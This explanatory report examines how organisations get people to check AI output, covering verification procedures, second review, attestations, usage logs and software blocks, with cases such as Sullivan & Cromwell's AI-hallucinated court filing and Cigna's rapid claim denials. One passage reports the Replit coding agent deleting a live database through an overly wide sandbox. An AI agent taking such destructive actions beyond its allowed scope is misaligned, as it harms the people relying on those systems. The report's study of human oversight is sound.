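A useful written procedure states what the reviewer must verify and against what. "Review AI output before use" specifies neither. A law firm could instead require the reviewer to open the court's own report of each cited case, confirm that the case exists, read the cited passage and compare any quotation word for word. The reviewer then knows when she has finished, and somebody else can repeat the check and compare results. For work like Purolea's, the procedure also needs a step in which the reviewer goes through the list of legal requirements and checks that the draft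 covers each one.

Telling people that they must verify is not enough to make them do it, at least in the laboratory. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on five studies, describes one in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a simulated flight. An automated aid prompted them to press buttons, and it was wrong six times. The gauges and map on the same screen were always right, and the students knew it. Some students were told that they could check the aid against these instruments, and others were told that they must.

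Crews that had to check followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews that could choose whether to check, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no reliable difference either. A third group, which received an explanation of automation bias, did better, but that result is more about training than rules. With only about 32 crews in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and the students had little at stake. Still, checking required only a look at another part of the screen, and crews that had to do it followed more than half of the wrong instructions on average.

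The procedure should also name the verifier, because when a whole team is responsible for a queue of outputs, each member can reasonably assume that a colleague has checked them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which discusses Article 26, warns that companies point to an organisation chart and assume it proves oversight. It says better evidence is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened. Naming someone is easy, but a manager can do it without freeing any of that person's time for checking. The procedure should also name a substitute, or the check will lapse whenever the verifier is ill.

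An exception route lets people depart from the procedure openly, as the water company in the first section would need to do for its flood warning. Without one, staff facing a real emergency have to choose between causing harm and breaking the rule, and those who break it have a reason to hide it. If the route is too easy, a team can end up using it routinely in place of the procedure, which is why someone should count the exceptions. Evidence on how well exception routes work for AI output seems to be lacking, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning like this.

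### Adding a second person

Some organisations separate the person who prompts the AI from the person who checks the result. Someone who has spent an hour getting a model to produce a good summary wants it to be finished, and may read her intended meaning into an ambiguous sentence. A colleague has neither problem, but lacks her knowledge of the file and may have to read the whole source to catch a mistake she would have spotted at once. No experiment on AI output appears to have compared checking by the prompter with checking by a colleague, and a team of two may have nobody to spare for a separate check.

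Second review adds another person, who checks after the first has finished. Its value depends heavily on whether each reviewer checks as thoroughly as they would alone. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 outputs a week are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors. If both reviewers check everything, and the second is just as likely to catch an error that the first has missed, 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 errors get through. If each relaxes because the other is there, the first might check a random 60% of outputs and the second a random 40%. The first would then miss 52% of the errors and the second 68% of those that remain, so 50 × 0.52 × 0.68, or about 18, would get through.

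| Arrangement | Hours of checking | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks everything | 100 | 10 |
| Two reviewers each check everything | 200 | 2 |
| Two reviewers each rely partly on the other | 100 | about 18 |

In the last row, the organisation pays for as many hours as it would with one careful reviewer but lets through nearly twice as many errors. Some outputs get two checks while others get none. The figure of 2 is also probably too low, because the errors the first reviewer misses tend to be the hard ones, and the second is likely to miss more than 20% of those.

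Skitka's study partly supports the worry. In half of the crews, the second member shared responsibility for watching the instruments, and these crews made about as many errors as people working alone. Skitka suggests that one reason a second person might not help is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. However, the second student also had multiplication problems to do, and the two watched the same screen at the same time. A reviewer who takes the document away and checks it against the source might do better, so the study is only indirect evidence about separate review.

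### Attestations and sanctions

A signed attestation goes further than a bare sign-off because the reviewer states that she carried out particular steps. "Approved, J. Patel" is hard to prove false, but Patel would have to lie to sign "I opened all 14 cited cases in the court's database and read the cited passages" without having done so. Most people are probably more reluctant to lie than to click a button, though there also seem to be no direct tests of attestation for AI output.

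Laws already use signatures in this way. Even before House Bill 2175, Arizona required a medical director to sign any direct denial of prior authorisation and to explain in writing why the insurer refused the treatment, according to an Arizona Legislature (2025) summary of the bill. The explanation probably matters more than the signature, because the director has to find reasons for the denial. But an AI tool can draft the reasons too, in which case they are no better evidence of review than the signature. Attestations also become less effective with repetition, because someone who signs the same sentence forty times a day will soon stop reading it.

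Sanctions give people a reason to follow the rule when nobody is watching, but only if they think a breach might be discovered. Suppose somebody later notices one in ten of the errors that a proper check would have caught in the worked example. A reviewer then gets into trouble about once in every 250 skipped checks (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004), and by then she has saved 25 hours. The threat of dismissal might still deter her, but a reprimand probably wouldn't. It may be easier to raise the chance of detection than to make the penalty harsher.

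Harsh penalties could give employees more reason to hide their use of AI, which more than half of those in the Melbourne survey had already done. An employer that punishes every missed error will punish careful reviewers too, and reviewers may start rejecting good outputs to be safe. It seems better to punish reviewers for falsely recording a check than for honestly missing an error. Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the tool. According to Data Protection Report's summary, the ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the AI.

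### Sullivan & Cromwell's filing

A court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in the United States, tested several of these controls together in April 2026. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that on 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and contained inaccurate citations. Some of the errors were AI hallucinations. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologised in a letter to the judge. The firm's list of the errors ran to three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

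The firm already had rules, according to Dietderich's account, quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Each lawyer had to complete two training modules before getting access to generative AI, and the firm tracked and verified completion. The training warned of invented citations and told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Firm policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently.

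Dietderich told the judge that people preparing the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy. The firm's separate review of legal citations also missed the errors. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found them. The verification rule, recorded training and second review had all failed. Filing the motion was also a form of attestation, because a lawyer who files one in a US bankruptcy court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis.

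None of these controls required anyone to prove that they had opened the cited cases. The training record showed only that lawyers had finished a course. "Trust nothing and verify everything" is a very strict standard, but it doesn't specify what a lawyer should compare with what, although the firm's policies on citations may have been more exact. There is no public account of what the second reviewer did. The reviewer may have looked at the format of the citations, checked a few of them, or trusted that the first lawyer had done it.

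The opponents had a motive that the firm's own reviewers lacked, since every error they found helped their client. They were also independent of whoever drafted the motion. An organisation can partly imitate this by rewarding reviewers for the errors they find. It can't count on outside opponents to find them, because opponents never see most AI-drafted documents, such as internal memos or letters to customers.

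Limited resources can't easily explain this failure. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, points out that many of the filings in the database of AI-invented material come from small practices or from people without a lawyer. Sullivan & Cromwell, however, is among the most profitable firms in the world. Haste is a likelier cause, since the motion asked for urgent relief, but that is a guess.

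This case shows that written rules, training records and a second reviewer are not enough. Lawyers at the firm knew that skipping verification broke the rules, and at least one of them apparently skipped it anyway. The controls may still have been useful, because the public doesn't hear about any invented citations that the firm's lawyers caught before filing. The effect of sanctions is also unclear, since the firm has not disclosed who was responsible or whether it disciplined anyone, according to Legal Cheek.

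### Does being accountable make people check?

Sanctions are one way to make people answer for a check. Psychologists have tested whether people verify more when they expect to account for what they did, with mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than students who didn't.

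The effect didn't clearly carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran simulated flights with pilots used to highly automated cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers reanalyzed the results, they found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association among students and commercial pilots, though it may draw on the same experiments.

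One possible explanation is that professional pilots already feel responsible, so an experimenter's announcement adds nothing, while students start with little sense of responsibility and can gain some. If so, a new signature line would help most with staff who don't yet think of checking as their job, and least with doctors or lawyers whose licences already depend on it. Another is that careful people both feel accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. The comparison between pilots can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't decide who felt accountable.

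In another of Skitka's studies, students who thought that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, both by missing events that it failed to announce and by following its wrong instructions. The belief may have made them careless. But they answered the questions after the task, so students who had relied on the aid may have described it that way in hindsight.

The student experiment remains the best evidence that accountability can reduce errors, because the researchers controlled who was accountable. Adding a name to a form may well not bring the same benefit. The students knew they would have to answer for what they did, but a reviewer doesn't have to if nobody ever asks about the sign-offs.

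### When the named person had no real control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the person nearest to it, even if that person had little control over what it did. In her comparison, the human operator shields the system and the organisation behind it from blame, as the crumple zone of a car protects the people inside in a crash.

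This can easily happen in AI review. A reviewer may have 60 hours for 100 hours of checking, no access to the source, or a manager who complains whenever she holds up the queue. If she approves a wrong output and it harms a customer, the organisation can use her recorded approval to show that it had a human check and that she failed.

Experiments on how people share responsibility with machines suggest that the risk is real. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) concludes that when a system is far more capable than its user, the user may correctly feel that she contributes little to the result. Outside observers, such as managers, may overestimate her contribution and hold her responsible for a bad outcome even though she was right to trust the system. The paper also warns that such users may interfere more than necessary and worsen overall performance. Putting more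 pressure on the reviewer of a very accurate tool could therefore raise the false correction rate without catching many more errors.

Checks can be enforced only if a specific person or group has the duty to do them. Otherwise, no one is responsible when an output goes unverified, and there is no one to ask what happened. The FDA could act against Purolea because the regulation makes a quality unit responsible for approving procedures, and it could reject the owner's explanation because an AI agent can't take over that duty. Assigning the duty can also protect the reviewer. A caseworker who is formally responsible for a check can cite that duty when she refuses to sign or asks for the original file, and her manager must take it seriously.

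Elish's argument is strongest against naming only the reviewer. Article 26 of the AI Act partly avoids this by making the deployer responsible for appointing overseers and for giving them authority and support. An employer can do the same before December 2027 by also naming the manager who sets the reviewer's workload. If a reviewer honestly reports that she checked 600 of 1,000 outputs in the 60 hours she had, the other 400 are that manager's responsibility.

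## What can usage logs show about whether people checked?

A manager who has to answer for those 400 outputs needs a way to learn about them that doesn't rely on the reviewer's honesty. A usage log, which software records automatically as people work, can provide some of this information. Logs are better at revealing missed checks than at confirming that checks took place, and even then they need to contain more than most organisations record.

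### What to record

Zeltser points out in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that ordinary audit logs record what the employee did but rarely link it to what the AI suggested. If a loan officer refuses an application because an assistant recommended it, the loan system records only that she refused. Anyone investigating later would attribute the whole decision to her.

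A log can help with verification only if it holds both the AI's output and the person's response to it. The table shows one record from an imaginary housing office, where a reviewer compares AI summaries with tenants' letters.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| User | Reviewer 14 |
| Tool and model version | Letter summariser 3.2, model build of 4 August |
| Input | Letter on file 2291 (two pages), with the prompt "Summarise the request and any deadline" |
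| Output as shown | "The tenant asks for a boiler repair by 21 September." |
| Time shown | 10:42:07 |
| Sources opened | Page 1 at 10:42:31 |
| Edits | "21 September" changed to "12 September" |
| Decision | Accepted with edits |
| Reason | Wrong date |
| Time of decision | 10:43:52 |

The reviewer took 105 seconds, opened the first page and corrected a date, so she almost certainly compared the date with the letter. She didn't open the second page, so unless she had a paper copy, she can't have noticed anything the summary left out from that page, such as a sick child in the flat.

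The log needs to include the output as shown because running the same prompt again may produce different text. It also needs to include the version because an update can change a tool's error rate without changing its name. In *ARISMA*, a proposed guideline for literature reviews that use AI, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) similarly ask research teams to document the task, tool, version, prompt and rule for human oversight. They consulted 21 experts on the draft but haven't tested whether keeping such records reduces errors.

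### Turning records into measures

From records like this one, an organisation can calculate the acceptance rate, the override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change), the time per decision, the size of edits and the share of decisions for which the reviewer opened the source. The median time is safer to use than the mean, because one output left on screen over lunch can distort the mean. Edit size can also mislead, because changing one digit in a dose matters more than rewriting a paragraph for style.

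These measures mean more when reviewers get similar work. Suppose the office assigns 400 summaries at random to each of three reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs rejected or changed | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Override rate | 5% | 4.25% | 0.5% |
| Median time per decision | 70 seconds | 25 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Decisions with the source opened | 96% | 55% | 2% |

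Because the summaries were assigned at random, C is very unlikely to have received better ones. A gap as wide as the one between A and C would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Some of A's changes may have been false corrections, but C opened the letter for only 8 of 400 summaries and almost certainly didn't check the other 392 against their letters.

B is harder to judge. He may be good at telling which summaries need checking against the letter, or he may be guessing. Only a test with known errors could settle this, because the log doesn't record which summaries were wrong.

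### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known case of apparent rubber-stamping found through logs comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a claim review system at the insurer Cigna that was much simpler than a language model. Cigna listed the conditions for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial and passed it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for sign-off.

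According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that fifty denials took about ten seconds.

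Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials raises much the same concern without it. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 denials by one medical director in January and February 2022. If she had spent eight hours a day on nothing else for 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Anyone with the spreadsheet could have worked this out without a single timestamp. (Former Cigna doctors said that the spreadsheet counted denials. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about it.)

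Cigna had these figures and used them to measure productivity, sending its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A former official said that some executives had wondered whether such quick denials were legal, and that the legal department had approved the idea. If that is right, the doctors were following Cigna's procedure rather than evading it, and the procedure required their signature but left no time for a review.

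Cigna gives a different account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, the company says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and says it used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

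One version of this defence is reasonable. If fifty claims pair the same test with the same unlisted diagnosis, a doctor may have only one question to answer, and a minute spent on it would average 1.2 seconds per claim. That minute could be enough to confirm that the diagnosis isn't on the list, which the software had already done, but it couldn't show that a particular patient needed the test. ProPublica describes a man whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D. An outside doctor who read his medical record overturned the denial seven months after the test.

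Patients sued Cigna in 2023, arguing among other things that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions, because they were the ones using PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading of the plan, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even oversee the algorithm. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume the allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors actually worked.

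The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let some of the patients pursue two other claims, one for breach of Cigna's duties in running the plans and one under California's unfair competition law. Three of the six patients dropped out because a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the records contained no such letter for them. The patients believed that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to counter her declaration.

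By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million plan members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In August both sides had proposed that Cigna oppose this request by 11 January 2027 and that the patients reply by 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

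### Why the numbers mislead

The Cigna figures are extreme enough to be informative even if they are off by a factor of five. Most logs are less extreme, and a high acceptance rate may reflect careless reviewers, a good tool, or pressure to agree.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes such pressure at naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth. Its software predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, a log showing near-total agreement with the software would be very weak evidence of what the staff thought.

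Adding later corrections to the log helps only partly. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials among the rest could be much lower and would be hard to estimate from appeals alone. Some people have nevertheless described the figure as a "90% error rate" for the software.

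Time on screen is a weak measure of how carefully someone checked. A reviewer who knows the file may need only ten seconds, and a phone call taken halfway through a review will be counted as time spent checking. A reviewer can also spend a long time on the wrong parts. Jarmak describes a case in which a reviewer looks at a compact display of code changes and the record may not show whether she saw the riskiest decisions.

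Reviewers who know what their employer measures can also produce the right numbers without doing the work. They can wait if the measure is time, open and close the source if it is source views, or replace "however" with "but" if it is edits. A reviewer could open twenty outputs in separate tabs, leave them for six minutes and approve them all. Each record would show a six-minute review, and an analyst would catch this only by noticing that the reviewer had logged two hours of reviewing in six minutes.

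Using several measures together makes checks harder to fake, because a convincing fake then takes nearly as long as a real check. Faking is still possible, though, and employers may be tempted to record every scroll and keystroke. A measure that isn't used as a target is probably more trustworthy than a detailed one that affects someone's bonus.

### Missing entries and unread logs

An approved tool's log doesn't record work done with an unapproved tool. Network records might show that a work computer contacted a chatbot, but they wouldn't cover a caseworker's own phone.

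Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a similar gap in their data. Their study, *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, compared reports on falls and medication incidents at Singapore General Hospital. Supervisors could dictate a report to an AI tool, which drafted it and marked missing information. They noted in a separate record when they had used the tool, and these notes covered about 40% of eligible reports. The researchers couldn't use the other 60% as a comparison group because supervisors might have drafted some of those with AI without noting it.

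The missing letters in the Cigna case were stronger evidence because a company officer had declared that the process always produces a letter. A missing log entry is evidence only if the system writes an entry every time, so it's worth testing whether it does before relying on the gap.

The hospital required supervisors to verify and edit every draft before submitting it. The platform logged access and draft generation, but Teo and colleagues didn't analyse the logs. The logs might not have shown much about verification anyway, since a supervisor can generate a draft and submit it unread. Reports written with AI scored higher for completeness, averaging 13.6 points against 11.8 for older reports, but the study was about report quality and can't show how thoroughly supervisors had verified them.

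Many organisations probably keep logs in much the same way, in case they need to investigate something later. Such a log may help explain a mistake after it has done harm, but it won't prevent the next one unless someone has the job and the time to read it. Checking a few measures each month and then reading some individual records would be more useful than keeping a complete archive that nobody reads.

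### When to look closer and when to conclude

Most log signals have at least one innocent explanation. The exceptions are records that leave no room for the check to have happened.

| Signal | Possible innocent explanation | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate close to 100% | The tool is accurate | A closer look |
| One reviewer changes far fewer outputs than colleagues with randomly assigned work | The colleagues make false corrections | A closer look |
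| Time per decision falls over several months | Practice, or easier work | A closer look |
| Use of the approved tool suddenly drops | The team has less work | A closer look |
| An organisation used an output with no decision on record | An authorised exception, or a logging fault | A conclusion, after ruling these out |
| The reviewer never opened the required source | She had another copy, or a logging fault | A conclusion, after ruling these out |
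| Less time than anyone would need to read the output | One decision legitimately covered a batch | A conclusion, if the procedure requires individual review |

A closer look means reading the outputs and their sources, and asking the reviewer how she works. At most, the log can show that nobody did the required check. The output may still have been right, and the log doesn't record why the reviewer skipped the check. Reviewer C may have taken only four seconds out of indifference, or because nobody could clear the queue at a slower pace.

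### Privacy and trust

A log detailed enough to show that someone skipped a check also records their working day in detail. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and similar UK law, an employer that monitors staff needs a lawful basis and a stated purpose, and must not collect more data or keep it for longer than that purpose requires. Consent is seldom a sound basis, because staff can't easily refuse. An employer that collects review times to find unchecked outputs can't simply reuse those times later to decide whom to make redundant.

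Staff may also have a collective say in logging. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to systems capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A German company with a works council would therefore normally need the council's agreement before turning on a log that identifies reviewers.

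The log contains other people's data too, such as the tenant's letter. Storing a reference to the letter on file is less intrusive than storing another copy, and it works as long as the office keeps the original. Deleting the source altogether goes too far, because it leaves nothing to check the output against. The tool in the Singapore study didn't retain audio, which reduced the sensitive material that could leak. But Teo and colleagues then had nothing to compare the reports with, so they had to leave accuracy out of their quality ratings.

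*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), by Ravid and colleagues, pooled earlier research and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitored workers reported somewhat more stress, although attitudes were better where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. The research covered many kinds of work and wasn't about people checking AI output, so a log might still help reviewers who get useful feedback from it. But if people resent the log, they may hide their use of AI, as they may under harsh penalties.

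Some design choices reduce the harm. The organisation can give managers team figures and open individual records only for a specific reason, though team figures give little privacy in a team of two. It can delete detailed records after a fixed period and keep only the totals, subject to any legal minimum such as the AI Act's six months. It can also tell reviewers what it records and let them see their own figures.

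Disciplining reviewers automatically based on a log signal is a bad idea, even when the signal is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of 200 reviewers rubber-stamp, and an alert for fast decisions flags 90% of them along with 10% of careful reviewers. It would flag 9 rubber-stampers and 19 careful reviewers, so about two-thirds of the warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong. Those 19 would quickly learn to leave outputs on screen for longer, making the log less useful for finding the 9 rubber-stampers.

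## Do software steps that cannot be skipped make people check?

A log can show that Reviewer C in the last section never opened 392 of the tenants' letters, but only after the housing office has used the summaries. Software can act earlier by holding back an output until the reviewer completes a specific step. Reviewers nearly always complete the step, because they can't continue working otherwise. It is less certain that they also compare the output with its source, and this depends a good deal on what the step requires them to do.

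### Controlling the route

The housing office could block other chatbots on its computers, so that any AI summary made on them comes from the approved tool, which sends its output to a reviewer. Nobody could use the wrong tool on a work computer by accident, and the log would cover more of the work. But a caseworker could still use her own phone, and many employees in the Melbourne survey had used public tools despite bans.

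A block later in the process works whichever tool somebody used. The office's case system could hold every letter until there is a record of who verified it and against what. This would stop the claims handler in the first section, who posted ten letters with the sign-off field blank, but not the finance manager who selected all her invoices and clicked "approve", because she supplied the record the system requires.

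The office also has to decide which documents the block covers. If it covers only AI output, a caseworker can paste in an AI summary and say she wrote it herself, and software can't reliably detect this. If it covers everything, reviewers also spend time on text written without AI. That may be worthwhile for a letter ending a tenancy, where a human mistake would do just as much harm, but it is hard to justify for routine notes.

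A sign-off can also stay on record after the text has changed. If a caseworker asks the AI to shorten a letter that a reviewer has already approved, the letter is still marked as approved even though nobody has read the new version. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend tying each approval to the exact action that the person reviewed and checking again if the details change. For documents, this means that any later edit should cancel the sign-off, perhaps with an exception for formatting.

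AI agents often come with controls of this kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Fifteen prompt users for approval while they run, and 16 let users limit what the agent can reach, such as which folders it may change. A limit works without anyone's attention once it is set, so it is more reliable than a prompt that people tire of answering.

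But someone can set the limit too wide. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens it a little and nothing narrows it again. They trace the Replit coding agent's deletion of a live database in July 2025 to a sandbox that let the agent change live systems during development work. A person who reviewed every line of the agent's code might not have noticed that the sandbox allowed this.

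### A block that delayed treatment

Hospitals tried near-absolute blocks long before generative AI. Software for ordering drugs often warns doctors about dangerous combinations, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a near-absolute block at two hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's health system.

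The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, a pop-up blocked any order that would combine the drugs, describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". To get past it, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned to warn the clinician, as was usual practice.

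The pop-up blocked 194 orders, and in 57% of these cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the other group, 148 orders would have triggered the block, and the figure was 13.5%. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts, so it doesn't seem to have become a routine way around the block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

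The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. Of the 52 patients whose orders it affected, four had problems. Two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. A third waited three days for the antibiotic, and a fourth, who was critically ill, went without the antibiotic, which was meant to prevent infection. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. At first, the board had been so sure the block would work that it doubted whether leaving half the clinicians without it was ethical.

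The 57% measures only whether people gave way to the block, and some of them probably made the wrong decision by doing so. The researchers also didn't establish how many bleeds the block prevented. It may have done more good than harm, but Strom and Schinnar say this is unclear.

The trial is a warning for anyone who wants to block unverified AI output. A housing office that holds back every unchecked letter will eventually hold back one about a gas leak. An exception route helps, but the hospitals had one, and four patients still went without a drug they needed. In the end, the researchers protected patients by checking every month whether the block was causing harm. An organisation can do the same by reading a sample of the outputs its software held up and finding out what harm the delay caused.

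### Extra work for disagreeing

A required field is a milder step than a block. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes one at a London teaching hospital, where an alert stopped staff from prescribing until they either assessed the patient's risk of a blood clot or clicked an override button and gave a reason. Requiring a reason adds work for staff who skip the assessment, as the hospital would want.

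If a review screen lets people accept AI output with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept. Beck and colleagues tested this in the emission figures experiment described in the first section. A randomly chosen half of the participants only had to say when they thought a figure was wrong. The others also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in.

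Participants who had to type the right figure flagged fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors. The abstract presents the requirement as a clear failure that "reduced human engagement", but the full results are less negative. These participants also rejected fewer right figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

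The journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April. Its abstract no longer mentions engagement, but it still reports the extra missed errors and omits the accuracy result. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that asking for corrections makes review worse, which the overall results don't show.

Two things could plausibly explain why false corrections fell. People who have to look up the right figure may find that the AI had it right, which is a benefit of checking. The typing may also discourage people from flagging a figure because of a vague doubt, which will suppress some justified doubts too.

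The balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the experiment, four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, far more than most offices would tolerate. Suppose, for illustration, that the typing raised the miss rate by 3 percentage points and cut the false correction rate by 9, which would fit an accuracy gain of about two points. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers would miss 1.5 more errors and make about 86 fewer false corrections. That would be a good trade when checking categories in a customer survey, but not when checking drug doses, because a missed error could seriously harm a patient.

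To avoid this trade-off, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct those that the first group flags. Marking an output wrong then takes no more work than marking it right. A small team could get some of this benefit by letting the reviewer flag errors as she goes and correct them all later, although she would still know that each flag means more work for her.

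In the same experiment, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied, though they had measured these for fewer than half of the participants, a week earlier. People sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. An organisation might therefore gain more from choosing who reviews than from adding another field to the form. However, the participants saw only ten tables, and extra typing could well discourage people more over a full day.

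### Opening the source and waiting

Software can keep the "approve" button inactive until the reviewer has opened the source. This would have stopped Reviewer C from approving summaries after four seconds without opening the letters, and it adds almost no work for careful reviewers, who would open the source anyway. But the software can't make anyone read the source. The radiologists in the first section had the mammogram in front of them and still accepted many wrong ratings.

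A minimum viewing time is easy to add and would have prevented those four-second approvals, but it is a poor substitute for a check. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged the figure correctly or incorrectly. They also didn't slow down for wrong figures. People who spent longer on the whole task were somewhat more accurate after adjustment for other differences, but making a fast reviewer wait wouldn't necessarily make her more careful.

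A delay could be more useful if it comes before the reviewer sees the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, describes an experiment with three such designs. They are called cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting advice. In one, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it. In another, they made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was still processing the image.

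The idea is that someone who already has an answer will notice when the AI disagrees and want to know why. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2021 experiment, forcing people to think reduced overreliance more than showing them explanations did. People often found the most effective versions frustrating, and frustrated staff look for another tool to bypass the check.

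Deciding before seeing the AI's output is most practical when that output is a single decision or fact, such as whether to pay a claim or what deadline a letter sets. Reviewers can't sensibly write a whole report before seeing the AI's draft, because the tool is meant to save them that work. They could still answer a few questions from the source first, such as what the tenant wants and by when.

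### Later tests of making people think first

Similar steps have since had less encouraging results with language models and in other kinds of decisions. In an experiment in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants worked on eight tasks with AI-generated answers, half of which contained planted hallucinations. Depending on their group, they wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's, read the source document first, or had a highlighting step. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models, cites a test of these three steps as evidence that forced steps may make automation bias worse.

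*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a psychiatric study in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence using AI recommendations. Three forced steps also failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, such steps are least effective for the reviewers who most need them.

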